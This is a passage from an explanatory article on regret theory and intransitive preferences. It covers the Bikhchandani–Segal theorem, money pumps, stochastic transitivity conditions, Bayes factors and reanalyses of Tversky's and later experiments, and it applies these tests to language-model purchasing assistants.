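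Portfolios K, L and M all have an average return of $3 million. K beats L, and L beats M, each with probability 2/3. M beats K with probability 5/9, because it wins whenever it pays $5 million (probability 1/3) and also when it pays $2 million and K pays $1 million (probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). So whichever portfolio an investor holds, one of the others will probably do better.

Steinhaus and Trybula found that when the gambles are independent, the smallest of the three winning probabilities in such a cycle can be at most about 61.8%. In the permuted gambles, all three probabilities are 66.7%, which is possible only because the same state determines what every gamble pays.

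### Why only expected utility is transitive

In *Transitive regret*, Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) argued that an agent whose preferences depend on regret and are transitive must be an expected-utility maximiser. On their account, caring about regret in a subtler way would not let an agent avoid cycles unless it maximised expected utility.

For the rule above, the proof is short. Take any amounts x > y > z and arrange them like the prizes in the table of permuted gambles. Going round the cycle, every comparison comes to [ψ(x, z) − ψ(x, y) − ψ(y, z)]/3. If this is positive, the agent has a cycle in one direction, and if it is negative, in the other. A transitive agent must therefore have ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) for all amounts. Now choose any reference amount r and define u(x) = ψ(x, r). It follows that

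ψ(x, y) = ψ(x, r) + ψ(r, y) = u(x) − u(y),

which is the expected-utility case.

The theorem also covers more general rules, such as giving extra weight to unlikely regrets instead of taking a plain average. The agent judges a "regret lottery", the list of ψ values with their probabilities. In the permuted gambles, A against B, B against C and C against A all produce the same regret lottery. So if the agent strictly prefers A to B, it must also prefer B to C and C to A, however it judges regret lotteries. It can avoid the cycle only by being indifferent between all three. The first step of the full proof extends this to any two gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

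Chang and Liu (2024) found a mistake in how Bikhchandani and Segal stated that step. In *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, they describe an agent that never regards a gamble as at least as good as any other, or even as itself. Its preferences are transitive, because it has no two comparisons to chain together, and they meet the other stated conditions. Yet it isn't indifferent between gambles with the same prizes and probabilities, because it cannot compare them.

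In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal replied that they had meant to assume completeness throughout, and agreed that the step fails without it. They also specified the kind of continuity they had in mind, which makes the step trivial because it treats two gambles with the same distribution of prizes as interchangeable from the start. They added that a weaker kind of continuity is enough, and cited a separate proof.

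The theorem still holds, but it applies only to agents that can compare every pair of gambles. An agent that can't compare some gambles might care about regret and still have no cyclic preferences.

It also matters whether the gambles share states. Bikhchandani and Segal note that when each gamble has its own source of chance, regret is compatible with some transitive preferences that depart from expected utility. For example, an agent that uses the signed square on the three independent portfolios prefers M to L, L to K and M to K, so its choices contain no cycle.

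### Small stakes and large ones

Bikhchandani and Segal prove that if an agent averages ψ over the states, as in the original theory, and has one cycle, it also has cycles among gambles arbitrarily close to any given gamble, and among gambles that are very far apart. To see why cycles exist among similar gambles, suppose all three permuted gambles pay €50 with probability 97%, and pay the amounts in the table in three further states with probability 1% each. The common €50 contributes nothing, so B against A now gives 0.01 × (1 + 1 − 4) = −0.02. The preference is weaker but has the same direction, so the cycle remains, which a tester can check directly.

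More general versions of the theory allow an agent to have cycles only among similar gambles or only among very different ones. Bikhchandani and Segal think that people's cycles probably weaken as the stakes grow. A difference of 8 may feel much more significant than two differences of 4, but it is less obvious that a difference of 8,000 feels much more significant than two of 4,000. They also suspect that cycles often come from not thinking carefully, and that people take more care over large decisions.

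The signed square cannot capture this because it makes the large difference count twice as much as the two smaller ones together, whether the amounts are 8, 4 and 0 or 8,000, 4,000 and 0. A purchasing assistant that shows a cycle over €8 gambles should therefore be tested again with amounts as large as those in a real contract.

### Larger menus and the money pump

The original theory covered only choices between two options. With three options, the agent has to decide which of the forgone results to compare its own with. Loomes and Sugden (1987) proposed an extension to handle this in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*. They argued that, under this extension, an agent with cyclic pairwise preferences would not get caught in an endless cycle and could not be bankrupted by a money pump.

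For example, an agent could handle a larger menu by comparing each gamble with each of the others and adding up the results. On the full menu of permuted gambles, A scores +2/3 against B and −2/3 against C, for a total of zero. B and C also total zero, so the agent is indifferent between all three and has no reason to pay for a swap. It prefers C to A only when those are the only two options. If its pairwise preferences also held on the full menu, it would regret every choice. The axioms in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (Sugden, 1993) let the preference between two acts depend on what else the agent could do.

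However, when comparisons are added up, adding an inferior gamble can change the agent's choice. Suppose a seller who wants to sell A adds a fourth gamble, D, which pays 1, 2 and 0 in the three states. D never pays more than A and sometimes pays less, so nobody should want it. But on the signed square, A beats D by 3, C beats it by 2.33 and B beats it by 1, so the agent, who was indifferent before, now chooses A. Adding D would not affect a rule that compared each gamble only with the best result available in each state, because D is never the best. Quiggin (1994) shows in *Regret Theory with General Choice Sets* that a simple requirement of non-manipulability determines the theory's form for larger menus.

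Loomes and Sugden's reply to the money pump seems sound for an agent that knows its full menu. It offers less protection to a language model that handles each offer in a fresh conversation, because the model sees only two gambles at a time. Suppose such a model follows the signed square, holds B, and can swap it for A at a cost of 10 cents. After the fee, A would leave it €1.10 worse off than B in two states and €1.90 better off in the third. The average signed square is (−1.21 − 1.21 + 3.61)/3 ≈ 0.40, which is positive, so the model accepts. For the same reason, it pays to swap A for C and then C for B, which leaves it holding B again with 30 cents less.

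### Are these cycles irrational?

Defenders of regret theory hold that cyclic choices need not be irrational. Sugden derives the theory for choices between two acts from axioms similar to the ones Savage used for expected utility. He drops transitivity, strengthens some of the other axioms and redefines what it means for one event to be as probable as another. The resulting agent violates transitivity, a familiar requirement of rationality, but its choices are far from arbitrary because they still follow the remaining axioms.

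Butler and Pogrebna defend cycles of probable winners with the example of a fund manager who rewards whichever broker picks the portfolio that does best over the year. A broker who wants the reward should choose K over L and L over M. If the broker then relied on transitivity to choose K over M, they would lose to M five times in nine. Businesses do use such incentives. Other writers disagree about whether these preferences are reasonable, and Butler and Pogrebna cite Pratt as an early critic.

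The example is convincing about the contest, but it shows less than it seems to about preferences over money. Someone in the contest wants to win, and their chance of winning with K depends on which portfolio it faces. Their preferences over chances of winning are transitive, because they always prefer a 5/9 chance to a 4/9 chance. The same is true of the princess who wanted the better boxer.

A defender of regret aversion can similarly say that getting €1 after turning down €3 is a different outcome from getting €1 after turning down €2. Then A chosen over B isn't the same option as A turned down for C, and the cycle disappears. This redescription is reasonable if the agent experiences regret, but harder to justify if the agent only receives the money. If a tester accepts redescriptions too readily, no choices will count as a cycle.

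Whether a purchasing assistant should compare results state by state depends on the company's goal. The comparison is appropriate if the company wants the assistant to outdo a rival buyer. But if the company only wants to save money, an assistant whose choices depend on what the rejected contract would have paid is making a mistake, because that amount doesn't affect the company's savings.

### The re-pairing test

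A regret-averse agent's choices depend on which prizes fall in the same state, whereas an expected-utility maximiser's depend only on the prizes and their probabilities. So a tester can keep each gamble's prizes and probabilities fixed, change which prizes fall in the same state, and see whether the agent's choices change.

Gambles that an expected-utility maximiser finds equally good are a poor choice for this test, because an indifferent agent may switch for no reason. It is better to make one gamble slightly more valuable. Suppose a fair die picks one of three equally likely states, and the gambles pay these amounts in euros:

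| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 21 | 31 | 11 |
| Q | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Q re-paired | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Each of P's prizes is €1 higher than the corresponding prize in Q. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less will choose P, however the prizes line up. The other two rules do not:

| Agent | P or Q | P or Q re-paired | Q or Q re-paired |
|---|---|---|---|
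| Expected-utility maximiser | P | P | indifferent |
| Regret-averse (signed square) | Q | P | Q re-paired |
| Chooses the more probable winner | P | Q re-paired | Q |

The regret-averse agent chooses Q over P because getting €19 more in state 3 outweighs getting €11 less in each of the other states. After re-pairing, P is €21 ahead in state 2 and only €9 behind in each of the others, so the agent chooses P. The agent that counts wins switches from P to Q instead.

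The last column is necessary to establish a cycle. An agent that preferred Q to P and P to the re-paired Q could have a consistent ranking with Q on top, perhaps because it especially wants money in state 3, as a company might if it already expected a loss in that state. But the regret-averse agent also prefers the re-paired Q to the original, which completes the cycle. Using a die that affects nothing else to determine the state helps rule out such reasons for valuing money more in one state than in another.

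The size of the extra payment determines how sensitive the test is. An agent that raised differences to the power 1.2 instead of squaring them would still be regret-averse, but it would choose P over Q. Reducing the extra euro to a few cents would reveal its regret aversion, but an expected-utility maximiser would then be nearly indifferent, so noise would affect more of its choices.

With a language model, re-pairing also changes the order of the numbers in the prompt, and the model might be reacting to that. As a control, the tester can reorder whole columns, which changes the layout but not the pairing. None of the three rules predicts a different choice in that case. The tester can also use a separate die for each gamble, so that no prizes are paired. All three agents should then choose P over Q, and one that doesn't has some other problem.

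A table with one column per state may itself make it easier to compare results state by state and to anticipate regret. Earlier tests relied on such tables, which is partly why Butler and Pogrebna used independent gambles in their experiment. A tester can describe the same gambles in sentences, stating what each one pays on each roll of the die. If the model's choices depend on the pairing only when it sees a table, the cycle is an effect of presentation.

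## How can a real cycle be told from noise?

A cycle in one set of answers is weak evidence of intransitive preferences. Choosing at random between each pair of three options produces a cycle a quarter of the time, and even an agent with a stable ranking can produce one by making a single mistake. Before attributing a cycle to an agent's preferences, a tester has to work out how often noise alone would produce one, which depends on the kind of noise.

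### How often a consistent agent looks cyclic

Suppose the purchasing assistant ranks A over B over C, but gets each comparison wrong with probability e, where e is below one half. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017) uses this assumption to model non-transitive answers.

Two patterns of answers form a cycle. In one, the assistant correctly chooses A over B and B over C, but wrongly chooses C over A. This takes one error and has probability e(1 − e)². In the other, it chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. This takes two errors and has probability e²(1 − e). The total probability of a cycle is therefore e(1 − e).

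| Error rate | Cycle with one error | Cycle with two errors | Any cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 3.2% | 16% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

At an error rate of 10%, nine out of ten cycles caused by errors run in the same direction. Errors here produce both directions equally often only when the agent is guessing, so otherwise a lopsided count is not good evidence of intransitive preferences. Yet many studies have tested for such preferences by checking whether a predicted cycle is more common than its reverse. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) lists several, including some of the experiments on regret theory.

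The direction also depends on which comparisons are hard. If the assistant errs 20% of the time when comparing A with B and B with C, but only 5% of the time when comparing A with C, the one-error cycle has a probability of 3.2% and the two-error cycle 3.8%. So a tester can't interpret the direction of a cycle without knowing the error rate for each pair.

Adding up cycles over a larger set of options is also misleading. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine options numbered from 0 to 101 and an agent that prefers the higher number in every pair but one, so reversing one comparison would give a perfect ranking. If the exception is that the agent prefers 0 to 2, its preferences contain one cyclic triple, but if it prefers 0 to 101 instead, they contain 100, one for each number in between.

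### Transitivity for choice probabilities

A better approach is to ask each question many times and estimate P(AB), the probability that the agent chooses A over B. Transitivity has several versions for these probabilities, and each version must hold however the options are labelled.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least ½, then P(AC) is at least ½. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, under the same conditions, P(AC) is at least the larger of P(AB) and P(BC).

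A third approach is to suppose that the agent has a mixture of transitive rankings and that each answer follows one of them, drawn at random. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with an academic who meets her student three days a week at the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C), always choosing the place nearest to where she has been teaching. Her ranking is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. As in Condorcet's voting paradox, the rankings combine into a cycle. Over many weeks, she makes each of three choices two thirds of the time, A over B, B over C and C over A, which breaks weak stochastic transitivity.

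A mixture cannot produce just any set of probabilities. No ranking puts A over B, B over C and C over A, so every ranking agrees with at most two of the three. Therefore P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA) can be at most 2. Since P(CA) = 1 − P(AC), this is the same as

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1,

which is known as the triangle inequality. The academic's choices satisfy it exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. With up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy every such inequality could have come from a mixture of rankings. With six or more, further conditions apply.

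Suppose an agent chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. It passes weak stochastic transitivity, because all three figures are above one half. It fails the strong condition, because 0.6 is less than 0.9. It also breaks the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. If 90% of the rankings put A over B and 90% put B over C, then at least 80% do both and therefore put A over C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) uses this example and the equal mixture to show that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor a mixture of rankings implies the other.

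| | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Weak | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, 10% errors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | holds | holds | holds |
| Three rankings in equal shares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | fails | fails | holds |
| One ranking, A and C hard to compare | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | holds | fails | fails |
| A cycle, 10% errors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | fails | fails | fails |

Failing all the conditions doesn't prove that a cycle is real, even though only the real cycle in this table fails them all. In another of Si's examples, the assistant buys laptops for two teams. It ranks C over A over B for the first team and B over C over A for the second. For each team, it picks the higher-ranked of two adjacent options 90% of the time, but the top option over the bottom one only 60% of the time. If a tester pools equal numbers of answers for the two teams, P(AB) and P(BC) come to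 0.65 and P(AC) to 0.1. All three conditions then fail, although the assistant's preferences have no cycle for either team.

### Which kinds of noise break which condition

In a single-score noise model, each option has a hidden score. The agent adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score and picks the option with the higher total. The wider the gap between two scores, the more reliably it picks the higher-scoring option. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the gap between A and C is at least as wide as the other two, so P(AC), the probability of picking A over C, must be at least as large as P(AB) and P(BC). This property is called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, in the Bradley-Terry model, P(AB) = 1/(1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))), where u is the hidden score, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give P(AB) = P(BC) = 0.73 and P(AC)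 = 0.88.

Choices can satisfy strong stochastic transitivity without fitting a Bradley-Terry model. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes a buyer who always takes the more economical of two cars if they differ by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise leans towards the more comfortable one. Cars 1 to 4 manage 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and car 1 is the most comfortable and car 4 the least. The buyer chooses car 1 over 2 with probability 0.75, 3 over 4 with probability 0.625, 1 over 3 with probability 0.875, and 2 over 4 every time. These choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but no Bradley-Terry scores fit them. The first two probabilities require a wider gap in score between cars 1 and 2 than between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both makes the gap between 1 and 3 wider than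 the gap between 2 and 4, but the last two probabilities require it to be narrower. So a Bradley-Terry model may fit an agent's answers badly just because the agent cares about two things.

An agent can fail the strong condition without having a cycle if some comparisons are harder than others. Si gives the example of a newly hired professor buying a laptop. She should find it easy to choose between two that differ only in colour, but harder to choose between different brands with different operating systems, speeds and storage. To represent this, the models divide the gap between two scores by the difficulty of comparing them:

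P(AB) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / c(A, B)),

where F is an increasing function that equals ½ at zero, and c measures difficulty. A harder comparison brings the probability closer to one half but never past it, so the agent still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

Many models also assume that difficulty behaves like distance, so comparing A with C can't be harder than the other two comparisons put together. This leads to an intermediate condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires P(AC) to be greater than the smaller of P(AB) and P(BC) unless all three are equal. Any probabilities that meet this condition also satisfy the triangle inequality, because P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) is then no greater than the larger of P(AB) and P(BC), and so at most 1. Breaking the triangle inequality is therefore a more serious failure than breaking the strong condition. With Bradley-Terry's F, an agent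 with P(AB) = P(BC) = 0.9 and P(AC) = 0.6 would have to find A and C more than five times as hard to compare as the other two pairs combined.

Correlated noise has a similar effect. Suppose laptops A and B are the same model and A is slightly cheaper. If the assistant misjudges that model's battery, the error is the same for both laptops and cancels out, so it might choose A over B 95% of the time. Laptop C is a different model, so errors don't cancel, and the assistant might choose B over C 55% of the time and A over C 57%. The strong condition fails because 0.57 is less than 0.95, but the assistant has a single ranking that puts A first. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) shows that the moderate condition covers several common models, including the probit model, whose normally distributed noise can be correlated in this way.

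A mixture of consistent rankings can also fail the strong condition. In an experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. These percentages could arise without any errors if 39% of people ranked Fruit Snacks first and the rest ranked KitKat first.

A triple can fail the strong condition without forming a cycle, and this can be common. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an automated judge's comparisons satisfied the weak condition in 98.4% of triples but the strong condition in only 80.2%.

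Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose a test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They order the options by average win rate and measure how far, on average, P(AC) falls short of the larger of P(AB) and P(BC). Even an agent that meets the strong condition will show some shortfall in a limited sample. They therefore simulate 1,000 sets of answers from an agent whose choices depend only on the gap between two options' average win rates, and check how often the simulated shortfall is at least as large as the real one.

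A shortfall too large to be chance is evidence against noise around a single score. Chawla and colleagues call choices that fail their test intransitive, but an agent with one ranking and some hard comparisons could also fail it. They favor a mixture of rankings as the explanation, but acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a mixture from correlated noise.

### Allowing for a limited number of answers

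The tester never sees the choice probabilities, only how often the agent picked each option. Suppose an agent is indifferent between three laptops and the tester asks it to choose between each pair 21 times. One laptop in each pair will get a majority by chance. Each majority is effectively a coin toss, so the three will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Asking 2,001 times wouldn't make a cycle less likely, because the majorities would be proportionally smaller but just as random. The tester therefore has to consider how large the majorities are.

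Counting how many inequalities an agent's answers break is also not enough, because the count ignores how large each violation is. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with ten coins tossed 20 times each. The coins may well be fair even if none gives exactly ten heads, as long as all come close. But if even one gives 20 heads, they are not all fair, whatever the others do. Testing each pair separately also causes trouble, because the chance that at least one test is wrong grows with the number of tests.

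The solution is to test all the inequalities at once. The usual p-values are wrong for such a test when the answers fall outside the region that the inequalities allow, because the best-fitting probabilities then lie on the region's edge. Regenwetter and colleagues use a corrected test for the mixture of rankings. They simulated 1,000 agents whose choice probabilities broke the inequalities for five options, with 20 answers per pair, and the test detected 76.6% of them. They picked these agents at random from everything outside the permitted region, so a test with the same number of answers would probably miss a larger share of agents with only slight violations.

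### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor can provide evidence for or against transitivity, whereas a p-value can only provide evidence against it. The factor is the probability of the answers under a model that requires transitivity, divided by their probability under a model that allows any choice probabilities. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) use this method to test language models in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, computing one factor for weak stochastic transitivity and another for the mixture of rankings. They count a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the condition, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

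If the unconstrained model initially gives all choice probabilities equal weight, the Bayes factor is the share of the model's probability that satisfies the condition after updating on the answers, divided by the share that satisfied it before.

With three options, a quarter of the possible combinations of majorities are cycles, so the share that satisfies weak stochastic transitivity is 75% before testing. Suppose the tester asks about each pair of laptops 20 times, and the assistant chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 13 times each. The share falls to about 26%. Dividing that by the original 75% gives a Bayes factor of about 0.34, which is inconclusive. If the assistant makes each choice 14 times instead, the Bayes factor falls to 0.15, which is substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity.

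The same 14 out of 20 would not be evidence against a mixture of rankings. The three frequencies add up to 2.1, just above the maximum of 2 for a mixture, and the Bayes factor for the triangle inequality is about 0.6. An assistant that switched between three transitive rankings could easily have given these answers, so a tester who computed only the first Bayes factor might report a cycle that isn't there.

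The number of options limits how much evidence a test can provide for transitivity. With three options, the share that satisfies the weak condition can rise only from 75% to 100%, so the factor cannot exceed 1.33. With n options there are n! rankings and 2^(n(n−1)/2) combinations of majorities. Four options give 24 rankings out of 64 combinations and a maximum factor of 2.67, which is still inconclusive. Five options give 120 out of 1,024 and a maximum of 8.5. Song and colleagues used sets of five gambles, the smallest size at which a perfectly consistent agent can pass their threshold for the weak condition.

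### Using repeated answers to estimate error

Choice probabilities can hide real cycles as well as suggest false ones. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on two days out of three, and has the opposite cycle on the third. Its preferences are cyclic every day, but it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, the same probabilities as for the academic with her three meeting places. No test based on choice probabilities alone can distinguish the two, and both satisfy the triangle inequality.

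Someone who asked all three questions on the same day would easily see the difference, because the academic would always give transitive answers and the other agent never would. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) therefore argue in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* that researchers should examine combinations of answers as well as choice probabilities. They also object that the usual tests treat repeated answers as independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is wrong if the agent's preferences change during the experiment.

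An alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that the agent has a fixed set of true preferences, transitive or not, within each block of questions, and that each answer may also contain an independent error. The tester asks every question at least twice in each block. Since the true preference is the same both times, any disagreement must come from error. If the error rate is e, two answers disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). An agent that contradicts itself on 18% of repeated pairs within blocks therefore has an error rate of 10%.

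Once the tester knows the error rate, they can calculate how often errors would produce a false cycle. At a 10% error rate, an agent with a transitive ranking produces the same cycle in both rounds of a block about 0.7% of the time. An agent with a real cycle shows it in both rounds with probability (0.9³)² ≈ 53%. A few dozen blocks should distinguish these two agents, even if other blocks follow different preferences. The model can also use a separate error rate for each question, which matters because some comparisons are closer than others. In *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping the order of two statements changed the automated judge's choice in 37% of the pairs where it was least confident, and in almost none where it was most confident.

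The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A language model at a temperature of zero may give the same wrong answer twice, which would make its error rate appear to be zero. If the tester swaps the order of the options between the two rounds, a model that always picks the first one will contradict itself every time. Independent errors would produce a disagreement rate of 2e(1 − e), which is never more than one half, so a higher rate points to a bias.

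A more basic difficulty is that the method works only if preferences last for a whole block. When a tester asks a language model each question in a fresh conversation, nothing carries over between answers. A model that drew one of the academic's three rankings for each answer would then produce a cycle in a third of its sets of three answers, and so would a model that drew one of the two opposite cycles for each answer. No number of repeats could distinguish the two models. If the tester asked all the questions in one conversation, the model might keep to a single ranking, but it could also adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones.

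### Using response times

An agent with one stable ranking can still violate weak stochastic transitivity if its noise is skewed. Suppose the agent values A one point above C, but underestimates the difference by 2 points 60% of the time and overestimates it by 3 points the other 40%. Its errors average zero, yet it chooses C over A 60% of the time. If it usually chooses A over B and B over C, its majority choices will form a cycle.

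*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses response times to tell real cycles from noise. People generally choose more slowly and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. So if a cycle comes from noise, at least one of its choices should tend to be slow. A cycle in which every choice is fast is harder to explain as noise.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that an agent chooses x over y when V(x, y) + ε is positive. V is the strength of the agent's preference, which need not be transitive, and ε is noise that can differ from pair to pair. Regret theory fits this framework, with its weighted sum of ψ values as V. They derive conditions on choice frequencies and response times that reveal the sign of V for a pair, whether or not the noise is symmetric. If the revealed signs form a cycle, the preferences themselves must be cyclic within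 this framework. They report such cycles in two sets of human data.

The method relies on the well-established fact that people take longer to make harder choices, and it is unclear what could replace response time for a language model. A model's response time depends on the hardware and on how much text it writes. The length of its reasoning, or the probability it gives to its chosen answer, might work instead, but a tester would first have to show that the measure tracks difficulty on comparisons where the better option is already known.

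## Do people have cyclic preferences?

Some people probably have cyclic preferences over some gambles, but much less often than the most famous experiments suggest. In an early experiment, May (1954) asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them gave answers that formed a cycle. The group's majority choices also formed a cycle, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that this can happen even when every member has transitive preferences.

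### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He used five gambles, each of which paid either a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

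Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as a slice of a wheel. The slices for neighbouring gambles differ by only 15 degrees (1/24 of the wheel), so a person might ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. That person would choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the slices for a and e differ by 60 degrees. If the person notices this difference and chooses the better chance of winning, they will choose e over a and complete the cycle.

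Tversky screened 18 volunteers and picked eight who seemed prone to such cycles. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering their earlier answers. He counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By that measure, almost all participants violated transitivity at least once.

Later analyses cast doubt on these results. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) reanalysed the data with a corrected test of weak stochastic transitivity and found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested whether each person's answers could have come from a mixture of rankings. Six of the eight people fell outside the limits for a mixture, but only one did so significantly, and another was borderline. If the ten people Tversky screened out would have passed, that makes one failure in 18, about as many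 as a test at the 5% level can produce by chance.

A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 supported Tversky, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not consider mixtures of rankings. They also found that researchers had cited Tversky's paper more than 600 times in 20 years, and Iverson and Falmagne's correction fewer than 25 times.

Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. They used Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, a second set in which every gamble paid $8.80 on average, and a third with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Only one student significantly violated the limits for a mixture, on the first two sets but not the third. Chance alone could produce two or three violations in 54 tests, but two from the same person are less likely, so this student may really have had cyclic preferences.

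The experiment also shows that counting cycles is misleading. The student who failed on Tversky's gambles had 29 cyclic triples out of a possible 200. Another student had 55 on the second set, yet a mixture of transitive rankings could easily explain those answers.

### Cycles in the direction of regret

In experiments published in 1989 and 1991, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden looked for cycles in the direction that regret theory predicts. Bikhchandani and Segal discuss a typical set of gambles: a risky one (a 30% chance of £18), a middling one (a 60% chance of £8) and a safe one (£4 for certain). Regret aversion can lead someone to choose middling over risky, safe over middling, and risky over safe, but never to the reverse cycle. In the 1991 study, about 20% of responses were cyclic, and most of those cycles ran in the predicted direction.

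Another possible explanation is the way the experimenters displayed the gambles. They used tables with a column for each range of numbered tickets. When the middling gamble appeared beside the risky one, its £8 prize took up two columns, one for tickets 1 to 30 and one for tickets 31 to 60, but beside the safe gamble it took up only one. People tend to give a prize more weight when it is split between columns, an effect researchers call event-splitting. This could make the middling gamble look better against the risky one than against the safe one, and so produce the predicted cycle even if regret played no part in people's choices.

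Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested this by repeating the experiment with every prize in the same number of columns throughout. Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, gives their figures for the £18, £8 and £4 gambles, which they showed to groups of 90 people. With the original tables, 12.2% of people showed the predicted cycle and 2.2% the reverse, compared with 11.1% and 3.3% with the corrected tables. The predicted cycle was still more common than the reverse, so Starmer and Sugden concluded that event-splitting did not cause the asymmetry.

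Starmer and Sugden also tried a third display, which showed each gamble as a strip and merged columns that held the same prize. This made the gambles harder to compare ticket by ticket. The predicted cycle became less common, and for some amounts the asymmetry disappeared. They inferred that regret affects choices more when the display makes ticket-by-ticket comparisons easy. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that some other cycles in the same study may contradict regret theory.

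Humphrey was not convinced that the experiment had ruled out event-splitting, because one group saw the original table and another saw the corrected one. The first question was identical in both tables, yet the groups answered it differently, perhaps because one group was more cautious. Such a difference could have hidden the effect of changing the table.

He therefore gave all the questions to the same 80 people, using strips throughout. In each of the nine sets of three gambles, 7.5% to 17.5% of people showed the predicted cycle, and at most 2.5% showed the reverse. The asymmetry was significant in eight sets. It remained when he repeated two of the sets, and raising the prizes by 75% barely changed the number of cycles. Event-splitting had a significant effect in only 2 of 21 comparisons.

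Humphrey still doubted that regret was the cause. In many of his questions, people would never find out what the other gamble would have paid, so they had little reason to anticipate regret.

Noise can also produce more cycles in one direction than the other. The most common ranking among Humphrey's participants put the safest gamble first and the riskiest last. Someone with this ranking will show the predicted cycle if they make just one mistake, choosing the riskiest gamble over the safest. If they instead mistakenly choose the riskiest over the middle one, they will appear to rank the gambles safest, riskiest, middle. Over the nine sets, 265 of the 720 patterns of answers matched the first ranking and only 25 matched the second. If people make mistakes equally often on every question, their error rate is therefore at most about 9%, which would produce at most about 50 of the predicted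 cycles, fewer than the 90 Humphrey found.

Noise could still explain all 90 if people make errors more often on some questions than on others. Risky and safe are the least alike of the three gambles, so they may be the hardest to compare. Sopher and Gigliotti (1993) repeated the 1991 experiment and found that transitive preferences with random errors could account for the results, but only if some error rates were above 25%.

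Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets in which researchers had pooled the answers of many people, including those of Loomes, Starmer and Sugden. Only 12 fell outside the limits for a mixture of rankings, four of them significantly. This is weaker evidence against cycles than it seems. In one of Humphrey's sets, 11 of the 80 people showed the predicted cycle and two showed the reverse. Of all 80, 70% chose middling over risky, 46% safe over middling, and 61% risky over safe. These proportions add up to about 1.78, well below the limit of 2, so the pooled answers would fall within the limits even if all 11 people really had cyclic preferences.

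### Gambles built for each person

Most experiments give everyone the same gambles, but those gambles may produce cycles in only a few people even if many are regret-averse. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014) avoided this problem by measuring each person's regret function and then building gambles that should make that person choose in a cycle. They tested 54 students and excluded four whose answers suggested confusion.

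The researchers first looked for amounts of money that were equally spaced in value for each student. Each student compared two gambles. One gave a one-third chance of €20 and otherwise €16, and the other gave a one-third chance of a larger prize and otherwise €11. The researchers found the larger prize that made the two gambles equally good to the student, which averaged €33. They then replaced the €20 with this amount and repeated the procedure, producing a sequence that averaged about €20, €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90. Each increase compensates for the same loss, getting €11 instead of €16, so each should be worth the same to the student.

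The second stage measured how much weight the students gave to larger differences. For example, one gamble paid the fifth amount with probability ¾ and €20 otherwise. Another paid the fourth amount with probability ¾ and an amount z otherwise, and the researchers found the z that made the two gambles equally good. The first gamble is ahead by one step with probability ¾, and the second is ahead by the difference between z and €20 with probability ¼. That difference must therefore count three times as much as one step. The average z was €42.70, which is less than two steps above €20 (about €46). Large differences thus counted for more than the sum of their steps, which is regret aversion. By this measure, 35 of the 50 students were regret-averse.

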